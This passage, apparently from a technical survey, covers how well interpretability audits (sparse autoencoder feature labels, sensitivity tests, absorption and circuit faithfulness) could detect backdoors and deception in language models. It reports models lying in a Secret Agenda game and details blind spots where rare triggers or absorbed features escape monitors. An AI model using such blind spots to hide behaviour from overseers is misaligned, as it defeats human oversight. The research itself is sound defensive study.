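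In *detection*, a language model reads a feature's label and a handful of excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, each excerpt has some tokens marked as active, and the model decides which excerpts are marked correctly. The *neighbour* test is a harder version of detection that takes its negative examples from the top excerpts of the ten features with the most similar directions, rather than from random text.

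Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active and inactive text, was above 80 per cent when the negatives were random but fell to about chance when they came from neighbouring features. The drop somewhat overstates the problem, because similar features are often active on the same text and the team didn't remove those cases. Still, many labels fit a whole family of features about equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists this as an open weakness of feature descriptions and recommends neighbouring features and other hard negatives as a remedy.

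The full paper that followed, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), tested labels on weaker activations as well as the strongest. Paulo and colleagues scored the labels of more than 500 features, each on 100 excerpts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that didn't. Labels written from the top excerpts alone were too narrow. They had higher specificity but lower sensitivity, and their sensitivity fell faster as activations became weaker. Labels written from the whole range covered more, although some were so broad that they conveyed little. Paulo and colleagues point out that evaluators who test only on the strongest activations would miss this difference.

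For someone who wants to rule out a hidden function, the broader labels are usually the safer choice.

### Which scores notice a wrong label

The choice of excerpts is one half of the problem, and the choice of score is the other. Oikarinen and colleagues, who contributed the neuron that is active on pets, found that 19 evaluation methods that look quite different share one form. An evaluator runs n inputs and makes two lists. The first, a, contains the unit's activation on each input. The second, c, records how far the labelled concept is present in each input. The evaluation is then some function of the two lists,

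score = s(a, c).

OpenAI's procedure uses a simulator to predict a neuron's activations from the explanation, then scores the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A typical study with human raters uses their judgements instead of a simulator's predictions, and its score is recall. Since the scoring function is separate from the predictions or judgements, researchers can compare different functions on the same lists of values. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 functions this way.

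For the pet neuron, a good function should rank "pet" above both "dog" and "animal". In the earlier figures, recall was the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision was the same for "pet" and "dog". Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5, so it ranks "pet" above both.

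The team turned this idea into two general tests. The *missing-labels test* takes the correct list c and deletes half of its positive entries at random, as if the label were too narrow. The *extra-labels test* adds as many false positive entries as there were true ones, as if the label were too broad. A score passes if it falls by at least 0.001 for more than 90 per cent of the units in both tests. The team used real units from vision and language models, and simulated units that match their concept perfectly and are active on from half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

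Only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) passed. The table shows how far some scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a simulated unit that is active on one input in 1,000.

| Score | Fall when half the labels are missing | Fall when the labels are doubled |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.15 | 0.15 |
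| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| AUC | 0.25 | 0.0008 |
| Correlation, top-and-random excerpts | 0.39 | 0.0002 |

Accuracy fails both tests because it counts every input correctly labelled as inactive as a success. If a unit is active on a share γ of inputs, deleting half of its positive labels creates errors on only γ/2 of all inputs. For a unit active on one input in 1,000, accuracy is still 99.95 per cent, and it is higher for rarer units.

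AUC, the area under the ROC curve, fails for a related reason. It is the probability that a random active input gets a higher value in c than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. Doubling the labels wrongly marks as many inactive inputs as there are active ones. If the unit is rarely active, these wrongly marked inputs are a tiny fraction of the inactive inputs, so a random comparison almost never includes one of them. For a unit active on a tenth of inputs, AUC fell by 0.08 in this test, a hundred times as much as in the table. SAE features are active on very few inputs, so AUC is a poor test of whether their labels are too broad.

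AUC and recall are as sensitive to missing labels for rare units as for common ones. Both fail because they ignore over-predictions, the less harmful error when an auditor wants to set a feature aside. Precision's failure is more dangerous, since a label can lose half its coverage without changing the score. Oikarinen and colleagues reasonably advise against relying on any failing score by itself, and the label "everything" would still pass on recall alone. But if an auditor had to pick one of these scores to supplement, recall would be a better starting point than precision.

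The last row of the table shows how OpenAI's choice of excerpts affects correlation, an otherwise good score. Correlation passes both tests on a uniform random sample of inputs, but on a sample that is half top excerpts and half random ones, it barely changes when a label is twice as broad as it should be. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations with very high original scores.

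In the same row, top-and-random sampling appears good at finding missed activations, with a fall of 0.39. I would not expect it to do as well in real audits, because the test deletes labels at random, which affects the strongest activations as much as any others. Explanations written from top excerpts mostly omit the weaker activations, which rarely appear in the sample.

### Passing scores still treat the errors alike

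All five passing scores fall by the same amount in the missing-labels test and the extra-labels test. This is sensible for finding the most accurate description of a unit, but it doesn't fit certification, where a missed activation could do 1,000 times as much harm as an over-prediction. The missing-labels test creates half as many errors as the extra-labels test, so each missed activation lowers these scores about as much as two over-predictions. For labels with only a few errors, the ratio is close to one to one.

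The tests also involve much larger errors than a backdoor would cause. If a label leaves out a share p of the unit's activations and is otherwise perfect, its F1 score is

(2 − 2p) / (2 − p).

Leaving out half of the activations lowers the F1 score by a third, but leaving out one in 100 lowers it by only 0.005. This is why the label "calendar dates" scored 0.995 in the earlier million-input example even though it left out the trigger. Leaving out one in 1,000 lowers the score by 0.0005, which is too little to count as a fall under the rule that Oikarinen and colleagues used.

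An auditor could give missed activations more weight in the score, but this doesn't help with activations that aren't in the sample. Recall is popular partly because it takes little work to measure. Raters need to look only at inputs on which the unit is active, and in practice they usually look only at those on which it is most active. An explanation can have 100 per cent recall on the top 20 excerpts of a corpus regardless of what the unit does at lower activations.

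### Newer audits and searches for counterexamples

Some recent papers report the two errors separately, and their results differ on which is more common. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64, and attributes the low recall to explanations that focus on top excerpts. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), automatic labelling has the opposite bias, towards high recall and low precision. The paper's example is a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows a "Hello", the label "Tom" gets a perfect score even though it is too broad. In an informal check, roughly half of the labels were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

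Both findings could be right. A label can be too broad because it ignores the context a feature requires, and also too narrow because it leaves out the feature's weaker activations. The test data determine which of these errors an evaluator sees, so we can't safely assume that automatic labels err on the harmless side. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) handles this well by using separate tests to penalise labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) counts all four possible outcomes for each feature, but it uses only 10 top-activating tokens and 15 random ones, so it again under-tests the weaker activations.

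Published labels have done poorly in direct checks. Neuronpedia is a public website with labels for many SAE features, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 200 of them, from one layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B model. For 155 features, even the excerpts that activated them most strongly had no coherent pattern. The labels were accurate for 23 of the other 45. An auditor who cleared features by reading these labels would have had a sound basis for about one in nine. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. Text written to fit the label didn't activate it.

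The score of a single label may be mostly noise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated several scoring methods with different corpora and different random draws of excerpts. Average scores were fairly stable. In the small model Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four corpora. But when only the random draw changed, stable differences between features accounted for 18 per cent of the variance in detection scores and practically none of it in simulation scores. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores are good enough for some comparisons, but not for an auditor deciding whether to clear a particular feature.

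Deliberately looking for counterexamples is more promising. OpenAI did a little of this in 2023, when it asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanations based on the results. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) made this search into a test. They selected SAE features that were much more active on worked-out reasoning than on ordinary web text, which is how other researchers had identified "reasoning features".

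The first test inserted a few of the tokens that most activated a feature into ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45 and 90 per cent of features became noticeably more active. For those that did not, the language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern the feature responded to and wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning. This text counted as a counterexample only if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on real reasoning. Phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given" were often enough. Gemini also tried to paraphrase reasoning so that the feature stopped activating, which tests how well the feature detects reasoning. It had up to ten rounds for each feature, and none of the 248 features it examined survived.

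Ma and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of reasoning, so they call activity on text without reasoning a false positive. For an auditor who relies on the label "reasoning" to clear the feature, the same event is a missed activation. The study shows that a targeted search can find many such errors that random excerpts would rarely include. Because the search stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind, it doesn't show how common these errors are in ordinary text.

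A failed search would be much harder to interpret. The attempts aren't a random sample, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply. The language model also based its guesses on text already known to activate the feature, which is a good way to discover that a "reasoning" feature responds to stock phrases but is unlikely to lead to a trigger made of 20 random letters.

### What a clean audit of a label is worth

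One clear counterexample is enough to refute a label, but supporting one takes a different kind of sample from those most studies use. An auditor could draw inputs at random from all those that activate the feature, even weakly, and check each against the label. If 300 inputs all fit, the auditor can use the 3/n rule to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of the feature's activations on the kind of text sampled fall outside the label.

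This needn't be expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with 100 excerpts per feature cost about $600 for 100,000 features with an open Llama model, so 300 excerpts for each of a million features would have cost about $18,000. The quality of the judge matters more than the cost. If the judge wrongly accepts half of the inputs that don't fit, the limit doubles to 2 per cent. Using human judges doesn't fully solve this, since *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which used crowd workers to evaluate neuron descriptions, notes that they often make labelling errors.

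A limit of 1 per cent would be far better evidence than a correlation on ten excerpts, but it would not rule out a trigger. In the million-input example, the trigger accounted for exactly 1 per cent of the unit's activations, and in a real corpus its share would probably be much smaller or zero.

Such an audit misses features that never activate on its text. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, about 15 per cent of the features in a large SAE were never active, and about 30 per cent were active fewer than 200 times. Using text closer to the SAE's training data reduced the share of inactive features to 1 per cent. But a feature that responds only to a backdoor's trigger would be inactive on both corpora. With no top excerpts, it would have no label or score and would be left out of any average over the labelled features. Auditors should therefore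 report how many features were inactive and count them as unexamined.

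## Tests of whether a feature fires whenever its concept appears

Activating examples can't show what a feature misses, so two features with the same label and equally convincing examples can perform very differently as monitors. One might fire on all harmful requests, while the other fires on only half of them, depending on some quirk of wording.

To measure misses, researchers need inputs that contain the concept, chosen without regard to whether the feature fires on them. They can write such inputs or study a concept simple enough that they can identify every case, such as the first letter of a word.

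### Writing new text for each feature

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features on texts written by a language model. They ran 2 million tokens of text through the model under study and collected 15 short excerpts on which each feature fired. Ten had the strongest activations, and five were drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. GPT-4.1-mini then read the excerpts, with the activating words marked, and wrote ten new texts with the traits the excerpts shared. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of these new texts on which it fires.

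Tian and colleagues did not give GPT-4.1-mini a label for the feature because they wanted to test only the feature. If a feature does not activate on text written to fit its label, the problem could be with either the label or the feature. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the prompt also made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

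Some generated texts may have failed to activate their feature because the language model wrote bad examples. To check this, human annotators compared 102 texts with real activating excerpts, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as "indistinguishable" from the real excerpts, compared with 83 per cent of the 24 texts that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 failing texts as unrelated, but rated all 16 texts written for some other feature as unrelated or weakly related. The samples are small and at least one annotator was also an author, but the check is convincing enough to rule out bad writing as the main cause of the failures.

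Some features may still respond to a subtler pattern that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the annotators noticed. An auditor reading the same excerpts would also misjudge when these features fire, even though the features aren't defective.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Most features did well. However, of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they fired on no more than half of the texts they should have fired on. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, and eight fired on none of the texts. For three of those eight, the test may be at fault, because the generated passages began with the words that were supposed to activate the feature. Across all tested features, the correlation between interpretability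 and sensitivity was only 0.24.

Ten texts per feature are enough to compare averages but not to certify a single feature. A feature that fires on 90 per cent of texts containing its concept has about a one in three chance of firing on all ten. Even if it does, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 26 per cent.

Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features had average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94, while those with about a million averaged 0.85 to 0.87. The average miss rate therefore roughly doubled as the *dictionary*, an SAE's full set of features, became 16 times as large. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven SAE designs, even after adjusting for how often features fire. This is a drawback for auditors, who might want a large dictionary because it can include features for rarer concepts.

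### The features that dropped out

These figures describe only a minority of features. The team sampled 10,000 from the million-feature SAE, but only 2,061 remained after two filters.

One filter removed features with fewer than 15 activating excerpts in the 2 million tokens, so a feature had to fire at least about once every 133,000 tokens on average. A feature that responds to a backdoor's trigger would almost certainly fire too rarely to pass. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis favours common features and may leave out important rare ones.

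The other filter probably removed far more. The team shortened each excerpt to ten tokens on either side of the activating word, which stopped many features from firing on their own examples. It then dropped any feature that fired on fewer than 90 per cent of its shortened excerpts. In a related set of million-feature SAEs, this filter alone excluded 79 per cent of the features it was applied to. This sensibly avoided penalising features for missing context, but some backdoors depend on distant context. In the backdoor that Hubinger and colleagues trained, the year in the prompt determined whether the model wrote vulnerable code. A feature that carries this information through a long program might depend on a date hundreds of tokens earlier, which the shortened excerpts would omit.

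Even for the features that remained, the test covers only text that resembles the examples. If all 15 excerpts for a "deception" feature come from political speeches, GPT-4.1-mini will write more political speeches. The feature could have a sensitivity of 1 and still never fire on lies about failed software tests.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption explains some of these failures to fire. An SAE might have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. All algebra is mathematics, so both features should fire on a page of algebra, but often only the algebra feature does. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption* and showed that SAE training encourages it.

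SAE training aims for accurate reconstruction from few active features. In one simple version, it minimises

reconstruction error + λ × number of active features,

where λ sets the price of each active feature. On a page of algebra, the network's activations contain a mathematics part and an algebra part. Separate features can rebuild them at a price of 2λ. But if the output direction of the "algebra" feature includes the mathematics part too, it can rebuild both by itself for λ. The "math" feature is then unnecessary on algebra, and training favours turning it off there. The reconstruction is just as good, so nothing in the training objective counts against the change.

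Chanin and colleagues tested this with artificial data made from four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one concept, present in 5 per cent of inputs, occur only with another, present in 25 per cent. The SAE's feature for the broader concept stopped firing whenever the narrower concept was present, so its recall fell to 80 per cent, though its precision remained perfect. The SAE now needed an average of 0.25 active features per input to represent the two concepts, down from 0.30.

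Many SAEs penalise the total strength of the activations instead of the number of active features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C²R* that this penalty also favours absorption. If the mathematics and algebra parts are perpendicular and each has length 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate features and √2, or about 1.41, for one combined feature.

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues used first letters, because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. One Gemma Scope SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word. Instead, a feature for "short" in its various forms fired. This second feature's direction overlapped only slightly with the direction for S, but it fired about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" feature normally did,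 so it contributed about as much of the S signal. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word. When the researchers first removed the S part from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main features do not fire at all and one other feature clearly takes over. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to absorption by several features at once.

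Absorption would cause a deception monitor to miss some lies. If the SAE has a separate feature for lies about test results, the general "deception" feature may not fire on those lies. An auditor who reads every feature's label could miss them too. The absorbing feature in the spelling example would naturally be labelled "the word short", with no mention of S. Likewise, a feature labelled "quarterly reports" could have absorbed part of a signal for deception, and the auditor would have no reason to examine it further.

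### Dictionaries designed to reduce absorption

Several newer SAE designs try to remove the incentive for absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE, small dictionaries sit inside larger ones, and each has to reconstruct the activations using only its own features. A general feature in the smallest dictionary therefore still has to cover algebra, even if a larger dictionary has a specialised feature for it. Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty, C²R, when features with similar directions share a concept across a batch of inputs. They compared C²R with Matryoshka, with the ordinary Batch TopK design, and with OrtSAE, which pushes the directions of features apart. The table shows the absorption scores, where lower is better.

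| Design | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption on two of the three models, with slightly worse reconstruction. The choice of model affected absorption even more than the SAE design did, since the ordinary SAE for Qwen had less absorption than the best one for Gemma.

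In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) replace single directions with groups of directions, six per group in their GPT-2 experiments. Training limits the number of active groups, so related concepts can share a group without counting further towards that limit. On GPT-2, absorption caused the main first-letter features to fire weakly or not at all in 8.7 per cent of cases, compared with 21.4 per cent for the best ordinary SAE. On Mistral 7B the rate fell from 17.0 to 4.4 per cent. For families of concepts such as weekdays, countries and animals, average absorption was 23.9 per cent, about half the 46.4 per cent of the best alternative but still high for a safety monitor. The groups were harder to describe in words, with an interpretability score of 83 per cent against 86 to 88 per cent for the other designs.

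*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach, assigning specialised features to general ones and letting a specialised feature fire only if its general feature fires too. If "algebra" is assigned to "math", "math" must fire wherever "algebra" does. This works only if training finds the right pairs, and Cao and colleagues report that some paired features still don't fit together in meaning. On GPT-2 small, absorption was about as low as with Matryoshka SAEs, but many more features never fired.

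Less absorption doesn't guarantee high sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were among the designs whose sensitivity fell as the SAEs got larger. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same useful features from one run to the next, so an auditor would have to repeat her tests after retraining the SAE.

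The absorption figures also come from concepts that are easy to label and fairly common. Jin and colleagues tested whether absorption is worse for rare letters and found rates below 0.1 for Q, J and X in an ordinary SAE, no higher than for common letters. That is mildly reassuring, but even Q is far more common than a backdoor's trigger.

### Concepts without a feature

An SAE may also have no feature for a concept, as with the SAEs trained on general text that lacked a good feature for refusal. Training gives a concept its own feature only if that lowers the average loss, and a rare concept hardly affects the average. Jin and colleagues trained their main SAEs on 500 million tokens. A trigger that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about five times in that text, and a trigger known only to an attacker wouldn't appear at all.

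A specific concept can also disappear into a more general one, the reverse of the "math" and "algebra" problem. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this saves cost in an idealised model. Suppose k related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present together. Each consists of a shared "fruit" part and a distinctive part of length α. Separate features reconstruct everything for kλ. A single "fruit" feature costs only λ but loses the distinctive parts, which adds an error of α²k. The single feature is at least as cheap when

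λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

With two concepts and α = 0.5, this happens once λ reaches 0.5. Concepts that differ only slightly from their relatives are therefore the first to lose their own features. This could matter if a dangerous variant of an ordinary behaviour looks almost the same inside the network. The formula matched simulated data well, but trained SAEs can mix the two strategies, so it describes the incentive but can't predict what will happen to a particular concept.

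Finally, no SAE reconstructs a network's activations perfectly:

activations = sum of the active features + error.

In their experiments, Chanin and colleagues added the SAE's reconstruction error back so that the model's output wouldn't change. An auditor who inspects only the features doesn't examine this error, although the network can use whatever it contains. A larger SAE may not solve this, because Engels and colleagues found that part of the error doesn't break down into linear directions, the only kind of component an ordinary SAE can represent.

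Researchers often measure the loss by replacing the activations with their reconstruction and checking how well the model still predicts text. A score of 100 per cent means the model predicts as well as before, and 0 per cent means it predicts as badly as with the activations set to zero. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 comparison, the best ordinary SAE scored 99.7 per cent and their own design scored 98.7 per cent. Their design had less absorption but left about four times as much of the model's performance unrecovered.

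Neither score puts a useful limit on the SAE's errors on rare inputs. If a trigger affects one token in 100,000 and the SAE loses everything relevant on those tokens, the score might fall by about 0.001 percentage points. An auditor can check whether a known behaviour survives the replacement, but if a backdoor is unknown, she wouldn't know which behaviour to check.

### Deception features and the Secret Agenda game

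DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features with "deception" in their labels fire when a model lies. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game with secret factions. Each model read an invented transcript of a game up to the sixth round. The model was playing the hidden Fascist Leader, and the other players were demanding to know its allegiance. It could admit the truth and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win. All 38 models lied at least once.

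The team tested 38 models for lying but examined features in only two model families, Gemma and Llama, so the evidence about interpretability comes only from those two. In Gemma, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

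The team steered Llama 3.3 70B by artificially raising or lowering features while the model wrote. They tried more than 100 features related to deception, but the model kept lying about its faction even when they turned the features down as far as possible. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for at least some topics.

The Gemma result refutes the claim that these features fire whenever the model lies, but it doesn't establish how often they miss, because the paper gives no miss rate with a confidence interval. The number of games per model ranged from 2 to 30, the team lost some records when a hosting platform closed, and the paper describes its findings as preliminary. The prompt also told the model to play "ruthlessly" and care only about winning. Bluffing under such instructions may differ internally from deceiving a user,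 so a feature that doesn't fire here might still fire on other lies. The steering result is even weaker evidence about detection, because a feature can track lies without causing them.

DeLeeuw and colleagues report a more hopeful result from a different task, in which they gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts meant to elicit insider trading. They compared SAE activations when the model made the trade with those when it refused. The two groups separated visibly in plots that pooled many features without using their labels. The researchers conclude that the pooled activations contain a signal that the individual labels do not show.

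This is weak evidence for a deception detector. Making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it, and the features that differed most between the groups had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". They may have responded only to the text of a trade order. The prompts also varied in wording, which could have affected both the activations and the decision to trade. The team picked the most distinctive features using the same 149 prompts it then plotted, and gave no error rate on new prompts. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some would differ between the groups by chance.

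*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) offers better support for the idea that SAE features jointly carry information about deception. On Gemma 2 27B, probes trained on SAE features detected deception about as well as probes trained on the raw activations, or slightly worse. However, training such probes requires examples of known lies.

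## Tests of circuits by switching off the rest of the model

A circuit is supposed to explain how a model produces a behavior such as lying, which even a feature that fired on every lie wouldn't show. It is a claim that certain parts of the model carry out a task and, by implication, that the rest doesn't matter for it. Researchers test the claim by switching off the rest and checking whether the output stays the same. Several well-known circuits reproduce the full model's output well on average but fail to on particular inputs, including most of those on which the model makes a mistake.

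### Replacing everything outside the circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied example, a circuit in the 2019 language model GPT-2 small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Some of the circuit's 26 attention heads detect that John appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

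Researchers can't just leave the output of the other parts blank, because later parts need some number to work with. They replace it with a value that carries no useful information about the prompt, which is known as *ablation*. There are several common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. This can break the model for no good reason, since later parts may rely on the output's usual level.
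- Mean ablation uses the part's average output over a set of reference prompts. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, in which no name appears twice. The averages contain no information about which name to choose, but they preserve what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.
- Resample ablation uses the part's output on one corrupted prompt, for instance the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Sally".
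- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least damage. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's loss on the task is as low as possible. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proves that no other replacement that ignores the input gives a lower loss.

The usual measure for a prompt is the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name higher on 99.3 per cent of prompts. Ablating everything outside the circuit changed the average by 0.46, so Wang and colleagues credit the circuit with 87 per cent of the model's performance.

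Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use a normalised version that works for any task:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

Here m is the circuit's performance, and b and b′ are the whole model's performance on the normal and corrupted prompts, respectively. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model does on normal prompts, and 0 means it does no better than the whole model does on corrupted ones.

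All three quantities are averages over the task's prompts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) likewise defines faithfulness as an expected value over the task's data. An average can hide individual errors. Suppose b′ is 0 and the model has a logit difference of 3.6 on 99 prompts and −0.5 on one, which it gets wrong. Then b is 3.559, and a circuit with a logit difference of 3.6 on all 100 prompts has a faithfulness of 1.01. The circuit's score is slightly higher because it fails to reproduce the model's only mistake.

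Large deviations in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the name circuit on each prompt separately. The scores varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

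An average like 87 per cent depends heavily on the test method as well as the circuit. The score fell when Miller and colleagues switched from mean to resample ablation, and rose when they ablated the connections between parts instead of whole parts. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero. Averaging before rather than after calculating the percentage also changed the score.

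Some tests also keep connections that the circuit leaves out. A common shortcut is to keep all the outgoing connections of any part that the circuit uses. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits defined as sets of connections, mainly for a copying task in five fairly small models, and found that this shortcut raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An auditor who relied on it could easily overlook that the circuit lacks an important connection.

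### Faithful but incomplete

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit is enough to do the task, at least on average. It doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, a property called *completeness*. A part missing from the circuit corresponds to a missed activation, and a surplus part corresponds to an over-prediction.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the whole task. A researcher who finds only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score. The omission shows up only when she removes the sub-circuit she found, because her circuit then has nothing left while the model carries on as before. To generalise this, they remove a set of parts K from both the circuit C and the model M and compare the average logit differences, F:

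incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

If a circuit is complete, the mismatch should be small for every possible set K. There are too many sets to test them all, so the team tested a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small values, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But a search that built K one part at a time, choosing parts to increase the mismatch, found values of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. As with feature labels, the deliberate search found a problem that the other samples had missed.

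Real models contain backup components. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over their function. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but found them only by examining the model again after the knockout.

Automated methods tend to leave out such parts, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Most methods corrupt connections one at a time and keep those whose corruption changes the output. If two connections form an OR gate, meaning either is enough, corrupting just one has no effect. A step-by-step search therefore discards the first connection it tries, finds that the output now depends on the other, and keeps that one. Methods that estimate each connection's effect separately can miss both. The usual preference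 for small circuits makes this worse, because the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness includes only one connection from each OR gate.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose also running the search in reverse, starting from a corrupted prompt and restoring connections one at a time. Restoring either side of an OR gate has a visible effect, so this search finds both. In GPT-2 small, removing the circuits found by the combined search damaged the model's performance more than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, which suggests that the ordinary ones left out more of what the model uses. But the two kinds of circuit had about the same faithfulness, so nobody would have detected the omissions from that score.

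Removing a circuit and measuring the damage is also a useful test. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls this "kill" and points out that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it. Shi and colleagues applied a strict version of the test to four circuits found in trained models. Only the circuit for repeating sequences passed. The other three, including the name circuit, failed because the rest of the model still contained information relevant to the task. None of the four passed a separate test of whether the circuit and the model perform equally well on random prompts, although two circuits deliberately built into networks passed every test.

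Shi and colleagues also found that they could remove about 20 per cent of the name circuit's connections, and about half of those in a circuit for comparing years, with little effect on faithfulness. Removal tests on the same two circuits gave an odd result, in which ablating only the circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model, at least when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts.

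### The worst inputs instead of the average

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from its model. They tested the name circuit and two others. The "greater-than" circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The "docstring" circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

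For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and ran the circuit with resample ablation on all million pairs. They measured the difference between the circuit's output and the model's using the *KL divergence*. It is zero if both give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows when the circuit gives a low probability to tokens to which the model gives a high one.

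In the main test, the two prompts in a pair could differ in every detail. The original studies of these circuits used more closely matched prompts, in which, for example, the names changed but the place and the object stayed the same. The table shows the results for both kinds of pairs.

| Circuit | Mean, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
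| Indirect object (names) | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The main test feeds the ablated parts information about a different place and object, which critics could call unfair. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that, according to the published explanation of the name circuit, places and objects play no role in choosing the name. If that explanation is right, changing them shouldn't matter much. Matching the place and object across prompts lowered the name circuit's mean divergence by almost 90 per cent, but its maximum by only 40 per cent.

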